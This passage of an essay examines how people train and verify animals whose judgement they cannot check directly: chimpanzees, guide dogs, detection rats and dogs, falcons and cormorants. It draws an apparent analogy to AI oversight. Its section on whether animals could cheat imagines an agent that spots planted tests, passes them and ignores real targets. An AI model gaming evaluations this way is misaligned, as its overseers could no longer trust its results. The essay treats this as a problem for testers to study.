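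The likely reason is that chimpanzees have a higher proportion of fast muscle fibres than humans, and fast fibres produce about four times as much power as slow ones. The individual fibres seem to be similar to human ones. *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers* (Degens, Bobbert and Scholz, 2025) found that fibres from bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relatives, were also no more powerful for their size than human fibres, though all the bonobo fibres came from a single animal.

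If chimpanzees are 1.5 times as strong as people per kilogram, a 45-kilogram chimpanzee would be about as strong as an untrained 68-kilogram person. This may explain why a 1943 study cited by Degens and colleagues found no difference in absolute strength between chimpanzees and people. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* reports a more recent pulling test in which five chimpanzees did almost twice as well as 42 people. Five animals are too few for a precise figure, but none of the better evidence suggests that chimpanzees are close to five times as strong as people.

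An adult chimpanzee also has long canine teeth and can grip with all four limbs, so it can do far more damage than one would expect from these figures. But it is much weaker than an ox.

### Travis, and adults that people stayed close to

Travis was a 14-year-old, 200-pound pet chimpanzee in Connecticut. His owner, Sandra Herold, had raised him almost like one of her own children. He could dress and bathe himself, use a computer and drink wine from a stemmed glass. In February 2009 he became agitated, and Herold's friend Charla Nash drove over to help calm him. The American Scholar's *Cute Primate Tricks?* reports that Travis tore off her nose, eyes and lips. Police shot him, and he disappeared into the surrounding woods. He was later found dead.

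Herold could see every day that Travis had learned human manners. But she couldn't predict from this what he would do when he was badly upset, just as an elephant's obedience on ordinary ground didn't predict whether it would step onto strange plastic.

Other people stayed close to home-raised chimpanzees for years. Janis Carter, a student the Temerlins had hired to clean Lucy's cage, went with Lucy to Gambia and, according to The Daily Beast's *The Tragedy—and Urgent Warning—Behind Lucy*, spent more than six years helping her adapt to life there. Bob Ingersoll got to know Nim well after Nim moved to a primate institute in Oklahoma, where Nim was often caged with other chimpanzees, according to WUSF (2008). Washoe lived to be 42, and some of the same people cared for her through most of her adult life. Some visitors who mixed freely with her remembered her as charming, although the carer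 with them could hardly have stopped an attack.

This story doesn't mean that Washoe never hurt anyone, and her admirers are more likely than other people to tell stories like it. Newspapers have the opposite bias, because they report maulings but not uneventful visits. Researchers can't work out the risk from Travis and Washoe alone. They would need to know how many adult chimpanzees had close contact with people, for how many hours, and how often they attacked.

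### The effects of growing up with people

Freeman and Ross (2014), in *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees*, compared 60 chimpanzees, including 36 former pets or performers, at six zoos and three sanctuaries. They used management records to estimate how much of its first four years each animal had spent with people and how much with other chimpanzees. Observers then watched the animals for 1,385 hours. The groups below include 59 of the 60 chimpanzees.

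| Company in the first four years | Animals | Time spent grooming others | Time others spent grooming them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people | 6 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Mixed | 32 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Mostly chimpanzees | 21 | 8.6% | 6.5% |

Chimpanzees maintain their relationships by grooming, so grooming less is a social handicap. The animals raised mostly among people also showed less sexual behaviour than those raised mostly among chimpanzees. The differences might have come partly from where the animals lived as adults, because those with similar histories tended to live at the same zoo or sanctuary.

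Freeman and Ross found no link between early human contact and aggression, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. Only six of the animals had grown up mostly with people, and physical attacks were so rare in every group that the average rounds to zero. The chimpanzees were also living with one another, and observers watched them from a safe place, so the study could not show how they would behave in a house with people.

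*Effects of Sex and Early Rearing Condition on Adult Behavior*, by Clay, Bard and Bloomsmith, hints at a link between close human care in infancy and later aggression towards people. It compared three groups of adult chimpanzees at the Yerkes research centre in Atlanta. Some had been raised by their mothers and some in a standard nursery. The third group grew up in the same nursery but also spent 20 hours a week, for their first year, with research assistants who groomed and played with them much as a chimpanzee mother would. About twenty years later, males from this third group behaved aggressively towards people in 1.2% of one-minute observation periods, compared with 0.4% for the other nursery males and 0.1% for males raised by their mothers. Rearing made no detectable difference in females.

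At most four males had received the extra care, and "aggression" included displays and hooting, so this result could easily be a fluke. But it fits Temple Grandin's explanation that bulls reared alone are dangerous because they treat people as members of their own herd. A chimpanzee that regards people as members of its group may compete with them for rank.

### Rival explanations

Adult strength helps explain when foster parents give up, because they can tolerate a bite from a young chimpanzee but not from an adult. Strength does not explain much by itself, since people work every day with oxen and horses, which are far stronger than chimpanzees.

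A second possibility is that chimpanzees, unlike dogs, are not domesticated. But elephants are not domesticated either, and some work with people for fifty years. Mahouts manage this with chains, hooks and the help of other elephants, and many mahouts die. A suburban family has none of these means of control and will not accept those deaths, so it may consider an animal a failure that an elephant camp would consider a success. Researchers could measure the effect of domestication by raising a domesticated species and its wild relative, such as dogs and wolves, in the same way. They cannot do this with chimpanzees because there are no domesticated ones, and producing them would take centuries.

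The loss of chimpanzee company harmed some of these animals. Savage-Rumbaugh was there when Lucy first met an adult male chimpanzee. He held out his hand, and Lucy was terrified and tried to get away. But Goblin grew up in a normal wild group and still bullied Smuts, and Freeman and Ross note that performing chimpanzees, many of which have some chimpanzee company, typically become unmanageable in adolescence too. A good test of whether chimpanzee company reduces attacks on people would give two groups of infants equal human care, give only one group chimpanzee companions, and record attacks until all the animals were adults.

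Chimpanzees may be too intelligent to live under human direction. They can learn to use keys, and a few captive apes have planned ahead against their keepers. But the known attacks by home-raised chimpanzees did not obviously require much intelligence. Terrace describes sudden outbursts, and Travis was already agitated when Nash arrived. Monkeys could be a useful comparison because they are also undomesticated, but weaker and less intelligent. If monkeys raised the same way attacked their owners just as often, intelligence would probably not be the main cause.

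The foster parents were always much better at general reasoning than the chimpanzees. They usually began raising them within days of birth and worked extremely hard at it, but this did not guarantee that they could live safely with the chimpanzees as adults. So superior human intelligence alone does not explain why domestication worked with dogs.

Raising more chimpanzees at home would not be enough to separate these explanations. Every chimpanzee is undomesticated, fairly intelligent and likely to grow strong, so researchers have to compare chimpanzees with other species, which differ in many other ways. The home-raised chimpanzees had different amounts of chimpanzee company, but almost everything else about their cases varied too. Gua, Viki, Washoe and Lucy were female, while Nim and Travis were male, and Clay and colleagues found that males were about five times as aggressive as females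 towards other chimpanzees. The foster parents also used different methods and stopped raising the chimpanzees at different ages.

Even a well-controlled experiment would need many more animals. Suppose that one of four chimpanzees raised with companions later attacked somebody, and three of four raised without them did. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, nearly half the time.

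## Guide dogs and detection animals that know what their handlers do not

A blind person waiting at a kerb can't check a guide dog's work the way Nim's teachers could check his signs, because the dog is reacting to cars the person can't see. Police officers who work with drug dogs and technicians who use rats to detect tuberculosis have the same difficulty, because they can't smell what their animals detect.

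Like elephants, these animals don't refute the objection, but they are useful here because people have had to work out how to train, test and trust an ability that people themselves lack.

### Guide dogs that refuse a command

A guide dog and its handler decide together when to cross a road. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, from the American guide dog school The Seeing Eye, explains what each does. The handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that might still hit them, such as one turning right on a red light, and if it sees one, it waits until the road is safe. Trainers call this *intelligent disobedience*, a trained refusal of a command that would endanger the handler. A dog should also refuse to step off the edge of a subway platform when there is no train.

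Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience* describes how trainers teach it:

1. The trainer teaches the dog to walk forward on command, using a click to tell it that a treat is coming.
2. The trainer leads the dog up to a barrier, ditch or low branch and says "forward", but clicks and gives the treat before the dog can take a step.
3. The trainer touches the obstacle, so that the dog connects it with standing still, and then encourages the dog to find a way around.
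4. Once the dog refuses reliably, the trainer moves on to narrow gaps and eventually to traffic.

The Israel Guide Dog Center also stages hazards, such as a car that reverses unexpectedly or a silent electric scooter, and rewards the dog for waiting. Methods were harsher around the 1990s, when trainers would rap an obstacle with a cane to alarm the dog, or walk it into a moving car, and many dogs dropped out.

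A guide dog has its own reasons to avoid cars and ditches. But it can walk under a branch that would hit its owner in the face, so it also has to learn how tall and wide a person is. Trainers report that dogs still obey "forward" when the path is clear.

All of this depends on a trainer who can see that a car is coming, and so knows the dog is right to stand still and can reward it immediately. A blind trainer working alone would sometimes reward a dog for stopping when there was no hazard. The blind handler who later takes the dog home relies on the dog's judgement, which sighted people have already checked many times on similar hazards.

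When the dog refuses, the handler has to pause, feel what the dog is doing, and not insist. The Center describes learning this trust as one of the hardest parts of training. One of its graduates, Eitan, was walking to work in Tel Aviv when he heard the beep of a pedestrian light and told his dog, Luna, to go forward. She didn't move. He tried again and she backed up slightly. Moments later a motorcycle ran the red light and sped through the crossing. The Center tells this story on a page that asks for donations, and guide dog schools have less reason to tell stories about dogs that stopped because they were distracted.

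Handlers can respond sensibly when a guide dog refuses to go on, even if they don't know whether the dog is right. Waiting wastes a few seconds if the dog is wrong, but overruling it could kill them both if it is right. The dog can veto a step or suggest a detour, but the handler still chooses the destination.

In Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues' *She's a dog at the end of the day*, 63 British guide dog owners said what they liked and disliked about their dogs' behaviour. They valued safe behaviour in traffic most, and their most common complaint was pulling. Confident dogs made their owners more confident, especially, according to Faunalytics' summary of the study, *Let Me Lead*, when a dog had rightly ignored a command. However, the interviews measured satisfaction, and an owner who never learns about a near miss may be satisfied with a careless dog. The owners had also volunteered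 for research through the charity that supplied their dogs, and one of the charity's employees interviewed them.

According to Faunalytics, most of the puppies that guide dog schools breed never qualify. A guide dog's reliability therefore also comes partly from sighted people rejecting the unreliable dogs.

### How to test a better nose

APOPO, a Belgian organisation based in Morogoro, Tanzania, trains giant African pouched rats to find landmines and tuberculosis (TB) by smell. The rats weigh one or two kilograms. APOPO's web page *HeroRATs* (2021, updated May 2026) presents both kinds of work as current.

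Clinics in poor countries usually diagnose TB by using a microscope to look for the bacteria in sputum, the mucus that patients cough up. This is cheap but misses many cases. *Using giant African pouched rats to detect human tuberculosis* (Poling, Mahoney and colleagues, 2015) reviews ten studies of whether rats can do better.

The rat walks along a cage with ten holes in the floor and a pot of sputum under each. During training, the trainers know which samples are positive and feed the rat only if it pauses for five seconds over a positive one. To test the rat, they mix in samples whose status they don't know and compare its responses with laboratory results.

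Two numbers describe its accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive samples that the rat identifies, and *specificity* is the share of negative samples that it correctly passes over. In one early study, the laboratory had tried to grow TB bacteria from every sample, which is the most reliable test. One rat's results were:

| | Rat paused | Rat moved on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB | 49 | 18 | 67 |
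| No TB | 52 | 698 | 750 |

Its sensitivity was 73% (49 of 67) and its specificity was 93% (698 of 750). Both figures matter because a rat that paused at every hole would have perfect sensitivity but be useless for telling positive samples from negative ones.

The chance that a pause is correct also depends on how common TB is among the people screened. Here about half of the rat's 101 pauses were correct. Suppose the same rat screened 10,000 people, 1% of whom had TB. It would find 73 of the 100 cases but also pause at about 690 samples from people without TB, so only about one pause in ten would be correct. A rat's alert is therefore a reason to do another test, and APOPO treats it as one.

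The rats' measured accuracy also depends on the test used to check them. *Rats sniff out pulmonary tuberculosis from sputum*, a meta-analysis of 53,181 samples, gives a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 88%. But in Mahoney, Weetjens and colleagues' *Pouched Rats' Detection of Tuberculosis in Human Sputum* (2012), which checked 910 samples by growing the bacteria, ten rats had an average sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 87%. The sensitivities probably differ because a microscope mainly finds samples with plenty of bacteria, which are also easier to smell, so using it as the standard leaves out many of the hardest cases.

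Rats detect hard samples better when they train on hard samples. In another experiment that Poling and colleagues review, five rats trained on samples as they arrived from the clinics, and five trained only on samples with few bacteria. On new samples with few bacteria, the first group's sensitivity was 55% and the second group's was 83%, with little difference in specificity. APOPO can't make much use of this finding because microscopists find low concentrations of bacteria hard to see, so it receives too few of these samples that are known to be positive.

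### Rats that find what their teachers missed

The rats learned from samples that microscopists had labelled, but they can find cases that microscopists miss. In 2009, clinics in Tanzania examined samples from 10,523 patients and found TB in 1,335 of them. APOPO's rats then smelled the same samples and flagged another 898 patients. APOPO's technicians rechecked those patients' samples under a microscope and confirmed 620 cases, which increased the total by nearly half.

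*Using giant African pouched rats to detect tuberculosis in human sputum samples*, which reports a similar increase of 43% in 2010, argues that the increase was too large to come only from examining samples a second time, with no contribution from the rats. The most direct check would be to re-examine a random set of samples that the rats had passed over and count the positives.

This result is encouraging for anyone who has to teach with imperfect answers, including AI developers who lack reliable labels. TB presumably smells much the same whether or not a technician spotted the bacteria, so a rat that has learned the smell can apply it to cases its teachers got wrong.

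The rats may have been wrong about the other 278 patients, or those patients may have had TB that the microscope missed twice. In another study, the rats flagged 63 of 228 patients whose samples had tested negative. Poling and colleagues suggest that some of these patients may have had too few bacteria for the laboratory tests to detect. The rats may instead have been smelling the effects of some other lung disease, since everyone in the study had come to a TB clinic with symptoms. Testing the rats on sputum from healthy people would help to distinguish between these explanations.

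Known samples can also teach an animal the wrong thing. Guest and colleagues trained dogs to detect disease in urine, and the dogs did well until their performance suddenly collapsed. *Working Dogs*, an editorial about research on such animals, attributes the collapse to a difference in how people had processed the samples. Every sample was labeled correctly, but during training the dogs had been helped by whether someone had put a test strip in the urine.

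### When nobody knows which alerts to reward

On a minefield, a leashed rat walks back and forth along a rope and scratches the ground when it smells explosive. During training, it gets a click and some banana for scratching within a metre of a buried mine. In real work, the handler doesn't know where the mines are, and so can't tell which scratches to reward. Rewarding every scratch might teach the rat to scratch anywhere, but if the handler rewards none, the rat gradually stops scratching, which psychologists call *extinction*.

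Mine-detection rats quickly become less accurate when they stop getting food for finding mines. *Evaluating Landmine-detection Rats in Operational Conditions* (Mahoney, Edwards and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which five rats found 97.8% of mines when rewarded with food. Without food, their accuracy fell within three days on average, and it took four days to recover once the food returned. False alarms did not rise significantly. Mahoney's doctoral thesis, *Mine Detection Rats* (2012), found that accuracy declined less if the rats also had rewarded sessions elsewhere on the training field.

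APOPO uses this remedy in the field. It buries inactive mines at known places near the real minefield, and the rats alternate between the two. To find out when this works, Mahoney and colleagues had rats search one plot without rewards each day and then a second plot with rewards. When both plots were grassy, four of five rats stayed accurate in the unrewarded plot, and the fifth began missing mines only after 48 days. The researchers then hoed the unrewarded plot to look like a minefield that machines had cleared of plants. Three of four rats became less accurate there after 18 to 26 days. The fourth, Bila, lasted 40 days but found 87% of the mines on bare soil, compared with 96% on grass.

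The rats had learned that they would get no banana on bare soil. They could smell as well as ever and kept finding mines on the grass, so anyone who judged them by their training results would have been badly misled.

Dogs do the same. For *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I*, Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues trained 18 dogs from shelters and rescue organisations to find smokeless gunpowder in two almost identical rooms. At first, one of three sniffing ports in each room released the smell in 90% of trials. The researchers then cut this to 10% in one room. In that room, the dogs found the powder in only 47% of the trials that included it, compared with 94% in the other room, and in more than half of all trials they ran out of time without completing a search or giving an answer. But when a dog did sniff the port with the powder, it alerted 98% of the time in either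 room, so the dogs missed the powder mostly because they had stopped looking, not because they had forgotten the smell or stopped reporting it.

All 18 recovered as soon as the smell became common again. In another experiment the effect lasted longer. Gazit and colleagues (2005), in *The role of context specificity in learning*, walked seven highly trained explosives dogs along one path that always had five hidden explosives and a similar path that never had any. Within a few sessions the dogs searched the empty path less thoroughly, and they later missed explosives on it. Hiding one explosive a day on that path for twelve days did not restore their motivation to search it, though they searched a new path normally. A dog that patrols the same clean airport corridor every day could easily start searching it less thoroughly too.

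### Planted samples, extra noses and second tests

The most direct remedy is to put known targets where the animal works. This is often dangerous or impractical with real explosives, so Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues tried a harmless substitute in *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies*. They trained 21 dogs on three explosives and one harmless smell. For six weeks, some dogs found nothing at work, some found only the harmless smell, and some found explosives. The dogs that had found nothing then missed many of the planted explosives, despite two refresher days elsewhere. The dogs that had found only the harmless smell were as good at finding explosives as the dogs that had found explosives during the six weeks.

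For rats, Mahoney, Cox and colleagues (2013), in *Reinforcement for Operational Mine Detection Rats*, tried leaving a small plastic bag of TNT on the ground and then removing it, so that only the smell remained. Six rats each searched for the spot three times under each condition:

| Time the bag was on the ground | Time since removal | Searches that found the spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Under 1 hour | 4 of 18 |
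| 16 hours | Under 1 hour | 17 of 18 |
| 16 hours | 1 day | 11 of 18 |
| 16 hours | 3 days | 9 of 18 |
| 16 hours | 6 days | 4 of 18 |

So a handler could put the bag out in the afternoon and reward the rat for finding the spot the next morning. Mahoney and colleagues warn that the rats might eventually learn to tell these spots from mines and respond only to the spots. The TB laboratory has an easier job, because it can mix known positive samples with unknown ones.

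Several animals can also check the same sample, which takes little extra time because rats work fast. The laboratory then has to decide how many must agree. Accepting a single alert finds more cases but raises more false alarms. In one study with six rats, requiring three alerts gave the best result, with sensitivity and specificity both at 94%, but the researchers had chosen positive samples with plenty of bacteria. Extra animals only help if they make different mistakes, so adding dogs would not help if they had all learned to smell the test strip.

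The last remedy is to confirm alerts by another method, such as growing the bacteria. For two evaluations in Mozambique, deminers searched the land with metal detectors, which can reveal mines that the rats missed. Seven rats scored above 95% in 2005, and teams of two rats found all 41 mines in 2010. If technicians retest only the samples that the rats flag, they will catch false alarms but not the patients whom the rats missed. To measure those misses, they need to include samples known to be positive or fully check some of the samples that the rats did not flag.

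### Handlers who influence the answer

A handler who thinks he knows the answer can cause a different problem from one who doesn't. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, had 18 police drug and explosives teams search four rooms in a church, twice each. They told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper marked the location of a scent. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives, but one room with paper and one without had hidden sausage and tennis balls to tempt the dogs.

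Every alert was therefore wrong, and the handlers reported 225 of them in 144 searches. In the rooms with red paper, they reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. According to UC Davis (2011), the researchers' university, the paper drew more alerts than the sausage and tennis balls. Since the dogs had no reason to care about red paper, the handlers' beliefs seem to have mattered more than the dogs' interests.

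However, the average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, so the paper mainly affected where the alerts were. This isn't surprising, because the handlers expected to find something in every room. A room they believed to be empty would have been a useful comparison.

The experiment also couldn't show how the handlers' beliefs led to the alerts they reported. A handler might have slowed down or stared at the paper, and the dog might have responded to that. Clever Hans, a German horse famous in the early twentieth century for seeming to count, was really reacting to tiny movements by the people watching him. It's also possible that the dog did nothing unusual and the handler saw an alert because he expected one. An observer wrote down only what the handlers reported. Lit, a former detection dog handler, wanted someone to repeat the study and film it.

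In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) make the same criticism and add that deceiving the handlers was unrealistic. On a real search, handlers are usually unsure whether there is anything to find, and nobody points to a spot and tells them a target is there. In their study, 20 professional and 39 amateur teams searched three areas, the last of which was empty. They told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets in total. Amateurs who were not told spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area, and their dogs looked back at them more often, but false alerts were no more common than among teams that were told.

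This is weaker evidence against Lit and colleagues than it first appears. When DeChant and colleagues asked the handlers afterwards whether they had expected a target in the last area, the two groups gave similar answers. If the handlers' beliefs did not differ, the study could hardly show whether belief matters. Each group also had only ten professional teams. A blog post, *is your k9 nose work dog working you* (2014), mentions another study in which dogs found targets regardless of what their handlers believed, though false alerts rose slightly there too, by a statistically insignificant amount.

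Whatever the cause, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the amateurs reported at least one false alert in DeChant and colleagues' empty area. False alerts matter most when other people act on them. American police can use an alert to help justify a search, although Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, stress that not every claimed alert is good enough. An officer who already suspects a driver could unknowingly prompt the dog to alert, then use the alert to justify a search.

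This is fairly easy to prevent in a test. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, the handler did not know where the explosive was and turned his back while the dog searched. A light then showed him whether the dog was right, so he knew whether to reward it. This works only because someone else knows where the explosive is.

A detection dog's performance can also depend partly on who is handling it, as with the elephants and the plastic sheet. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine detection dogs missed more targets with a second handler than with their first, and three of them did not work for the second handler at all.

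### Whether the animals could cheat

Guide dogs, detection dogs and pouched rats are a precedent for relying on judgements that people cannot make themselves. People have trusted these animals with their lives, and in Mozambique they have farmed and built on land that rats helped to clear of landmines. They could rely on the animals because someone could find out the right answer for a reasonable number of samples, and because the animals had no interest in hiding what they smelled.

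Dogs do have one small reason to mislead. *Canine detection for biodiversity protection* notes that a dog that has searched everywhere and found nothing may give a false alert in the hope of a reward. Handlers can discourage this by rewarding only alerts they know to be correct. An animal that wanted particular mines to stay in the ground would be much harder to deal with.

Such an animal would need to recognise when people were testing it. The rats on hoed soil and the dogs in the two rooms already adjusted their effort to the place they were in, without planning to deceive anyone. A planted sample is a fair test only if the animal can't tell it from the real thing, and the tester has to judge this with a weaker sense of smell. The researchers who used test strips missed a difference that helped their dogs. A rat that understood what the TNT bags were for could find every planted spot to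 earn its banana and still ignore the real mines.

Searching some of the same land again with metal detectors would still expose an uncooperative rat, because the detectors work without it. But deminers use rats partly to avoid searching everything by hand, so a rat they trusted less would save them less work.

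## Falcons and fishing cormorants that could leave

A trained falcon hunts loose, sometimes hundreds of metres from the falconer, and could fly away, whereas a mine-detection rat works on a leash and a guide dog wears a harness that its handler holds. Fishing cormorants have a similar reputation for diving loose and coming back with the catch, although fishermen keep many of them on leashes.

Falconers reason better than their falcons, but they have fewer ways to use that advantage than handlers of oxen or elephants, because reins, chains and hooks only work on an animal within reach.

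### From the glove to free flight

Falconry is hunting wild animals with trained birds of prey, which include hawks and eagles as well as falcons. The training usually goes like this:

1. The falconer accustoms the bird to people, mostly by carrying it on a gloved fist until it sits there calmly. Leather straps on its legs, called jesses, stop it from leaving.
2. The bird learns to eat on the glove, which a frightened bird will not do.
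3. The falconer holds out meat from a short distance, so that the bird has to hop to the glove. The hops gradually become flights.
4. Outdoors, the falconer ties a long, light line (a creance) to the bird and calls it from further and further away.
5. The bird learns to chase a lure, a bundle with meat attached that the falconer swings on a cord. It can see this from much further away than a piece of meat on a glove.
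6. Once the bird comes promptly every time, the falconer takes off the line.

Falconry relies almost entirely on positive reinforcement. A falconer can't put more pressure on a bird in a tree, the way a rider can tighten the reins on a horse that doesn't respond.

Swinging the lure harder can even make things worse. The animal trainer Karen Pryor, who developed her methods with dolphins in the 1960s, warns falconers that a signal for food becomes a reward in itself. A falconer who waves and swings the lure whenever the bird sits on a telephone pole may teach it to sit there. Pryor advises giving the signal mainly when the bird is already flying towards the falconer.

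A falconer can reward a falcon with game to hunt instead of meat from a bag. Some falcons circle overhead until the falconer or a dog drives game out of cover. To teach a young falcon to circle higher, the falconer flushes game the first time the bird circles at all, and the next time waits until it has climbed further. Pryor would add a whistle or a flash of light at the right moment, which she says speeds up the learning. She offers no comparison to support this, and acknowledges that falconers have managed without such signals for centuries.

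### Flying weight

A well-fed hawk has little reason to come back for a piece of meat, so falconers control how much it eats. A bird's *flying weight* is low enough that it is hungry enough to return, but not so low that it is too weak to hunt.

Toby Bradshaw (2010), in *Transcendence in sagebrush country*, gives figures for Harris's hawks, a species from the Americas that he had bred and flown for 28 seasons. In his example, a female weighs 1,000 grams at the end of her moult, after months of eating as much as she likes. Bradshaw would feed her 10–20 grams a day of lean meat, washed to make it less rich. After a few days, she would be losing 10–20 grams a day. Losing 15 grams a day for another week would bring her down to 895 grams. If she then comes when called and still flies strongly, that is her flying weight, and a strict falconer would try to keep her between about 885 and 905 grams.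 At that weight, 20–40 grams of meat a day would hold her steady, so even a small mistake in feeding can matter.

The right weight also changes. Hawks are less hungry in warm weather, and a fit hawk carries more muscle and less fat than an idle one of the same weight. Bradshaw considers weight a poor measure of a hawk's condition. Falconers use it because it is easy to read off a scale.

### Strict and relaxed weight control

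Bradshaw at first controlled his hawks' weight strictly. As a graduate student in Louisiana, he hunted rabbits in small fields beside busy roads and had to be able to call a hawk down from a tree or roof in an emergency. He then moved to Seattle, where for about twenty years he hunted mostly at weekends, often in industrial areas with fences and electrical transformers. His hawks flew best there within about 10 grams of a target weight.

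From about 2005 he spent seven or eight weeks each summer hunting in remote sagebrush in Oregon and Wyoming. The hawks flew hard for two or three hours a day and ate well from what they killed. After about three weeks of this, he found that he hardly needed to control their weight. Six females kept hunting with him at weights far above those at which they had made their first kills:

| Hawk | First kill | Later, in sagebrush | Increase |
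|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 787 g | 1,010 g | 28% |
| Shadow | 823 g | 1,111 g | 35% |
| Louise | 894 g | 1,025 g | 15% |
| Una | 913 g | 1,083 g | 19% |
| Vici | 791 g | 1,040 g | 32% |
| Whiskey | 832 g | 983 g | 18% |

These heavier hawks were not necessarily less hungry, because much of the added weight was muscle, which uses more energy than fat even at rest. Each hawk now needed 90–100 grams of fresh jackrabbit a day to maintain her weight. But Bradshaw says the best of them kept killing rabbits almost regardless of how much they had just eaten.

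He once went back to stricter weight control. Before a group hunt in Wyoming, he cut Vici's weight from 1,015–1,040 grams to 976 because he thought she might be harder to manage among strangers. On the first day she caught three cottontails but flew without much energy. He gave her a large meal, and the next day, at 1,009 grams, she overtook several other hawks to catch a big jackrabbit. This was one hawk on two days, and she may have needed a day to settle in, but it suggests that hunger can weaken a bird's performance without making it more cooperative.

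Bradshaw still kept some control over the hawks' weight. He weighed them before every hunt, and at the start of each season he cut their weight just enough that he could call them back to his truck. Some hawks got too heavy and began to hunt by themselves or refuse difficult chases.

### Hunger, habit or attachment

Bradshaw thinks habit and a social bond keep these hawks with him more than hunger does. Harris's hawks hunt in groups and share what they kill, which is unusual among birds of prey, so a hawk may well come to treat its falconer as a companion. A peregrine or goshawk normally hunts alone, and a falconer using the same method could easily lose one. Bradshaw says the method needs open country and suitable hawks.

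His comparison does not distinguish between these explanations. The hawks were novices when they made their first kills and experienced adults when they flew heavy, so by then they had had much longer to form the habit of returning. He usually flew two together, and a hawk that seemed to be following him may have been following the other hawk. A better test would be to fly a well-fed hawk alone and have her falconer and a stranger take turns calling her with the same food. If she came only to her falconer, hunger could not be the whole explanation.

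Shadow's record is some evidence that hunger alone didn't keep her from leaving. She killed more than 400 jackrabbits, over 100 of them in each of two seasons, so she could probably have fed herself for at least part of the year. But she may never have had reason to find this out. Conroy said his first oxen never knew they could run away, and a hawk that has gone home with a person after every hunt may not know it either.

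In *Husbandry and Management Guidelines For Demonstration Birds* (2016), a handbook for European zoos, Habben and Parry-Jones report that crows, parrots and caracaras (scavenging falcons) on public display sometimes take food from visitors, and that this has changed how they respond in flying shows. They advise weighing these birds and checking their behaviour before each show. They also warn that a trained bird may leave when somebody opens its aviary, and recommend double doors or at least safety flaps. Keepers need these most outside the show season, when the birds may not have trained or flown free for months.

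### Lost birds and telemetry

A bird can get lost without deciding to leave. It may chase something out of sight, kill it in thick cover, and eat so much that it has no interest in the lure until the next day. Falconers traditionally put bells on their birds to hear them nearby. Many now attach a small radio transmitter or GPS tracker as well, which lets them follow a bird for kilometres. Habben and Parry-Jones treat tracking and recovering lost birds as a standard part of running a flying display.

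It is much harder to say how often birds are lost for good. Bradshaw doesn't say how many of the 31 hawks he flew never came back, and a useful figure would have to separate birds missing for an hour from those never seen again. The rate would also vary with the species, the country and the falconer's skill.

Tracking transmitters make the number of lost birds a worse measure of whether birds want to come back. If a falconer tracks a hawk to a wood three kilometres away and tempts it down with meat, the hawk is not lost, even though it did not come back on its own. Tracking also makes it less risky to fly a bird that is only moderately hungry, so a falconer may relax weight control even if the bird is no more loyal.

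### Leashed cormorants in Japan

Cormorants chase fish underwater and swallow them whole. On the Nagara River in central Japan, a fishing master takes ten to twelve of them out after dark in a boat with a fire that attracts the fish. *Traditional Cormorant Fishing* (Kani, 2004) describes how the master holds each bird's leash in his left hand and untangles the leashes with his right. If one snags on something underwater, he has to free the bird quickly, because it will drown if it cannot come up within three minutes.

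Japan's fishing cormorants are caught in the wild. According to *Capturing Cormorants*, published by Japan's tourism ministry, MLIT, all ten places in the country with cormorant fishing get their birds from one stretch of coast in Ibaraki Prefecture. Trappers there hide behind a screen of straw and bamboo on a cliff where migrating cormorants rest. They tie live cormorants outside as decoys, and when a young wild bird lands, they hook it by the ankle and drag it under the screen. They keep only one in every ten to fifteen, choosing large, healthy birds about two years old. In 2018 only three men still trapped cormorants there.

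The demand for wild birds is old. Uda (2026), in *野生のウミウに強くこだわる理由* ("Why the insistence on wild sea cormorants"), notes that in 885 officials were sentenced to a beating because cormorants for the imperial court arrived late. Fishermen prefer birds from rough seas, which they consider stronger. Breeding their own would also mean leaving the birds alone in summer, when the fishermen need them.

A wild cormorant adapts to captivity fairly quickly, partly by copying the other birds. *History of Cormorant Fishing (Ukai)*, another MLIT page, says that new birds learn to dive, catch fish and give them up by copying. Masters usually introduce newcomers in pairs, because a bird introduced alone may be bullied or become withdrawn. The two birds sleep in one basket, train together, and often stay close for life. So a cormorant that settles down in Gifu may be more attached to its partner than to its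 master.

### How the neck cord divides the catch

Before fishing, the master ties a cord around the base of each bird's neck. Small fish slip past it into the stomach, but large ones stick in the throat, and the master pulls the bird in and squeezes them out. How tight the cord is determines how much of the catch the bird keeps. According to *鵜匠と鵜とのかたらい* ("Cormorant masters and their birds"), also from MLIT, masters adjust the cord for each bird, because one that is too tight can injure the bird and one that is too loose lets it eat the valuable fish.

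A tighter cord would also keep the birds hungrier and make them catch more. Kani says masters avoid this because it would exhaust the birds and shorten their lives. He reports that cormorants made to fish all year live about five years, compared with 15 to 20 on the Nagara, where they have a long winter rest. Even so, the Japanese word for cormorant fishing has come to mean exploiting workers.

The cord would also make escape less attractive, because a bird that got away wearing it could still swallow only small fish. This may not be why fishermen use it, and a cormorant probably does not work it out in advance, but the cord means that the bird is not simply choosing between working for a person and fishing for itself.

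### Untethered cormorants in China

Chinese fishermen breed their own cormorants, choosing the pairs and rearing the chicks, according to *権力と結びつく野生性* ("Wildness tied to power", 2021) by Shuhei Uda, an anthropologist who has studied cormorant fishing in China and Japan. Uda writes that he knows of no Chinese fishermen who use wild birds. Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is control of reproduction, so by that test the Chinese cormorants are domesticated and the Japanese ones are not.

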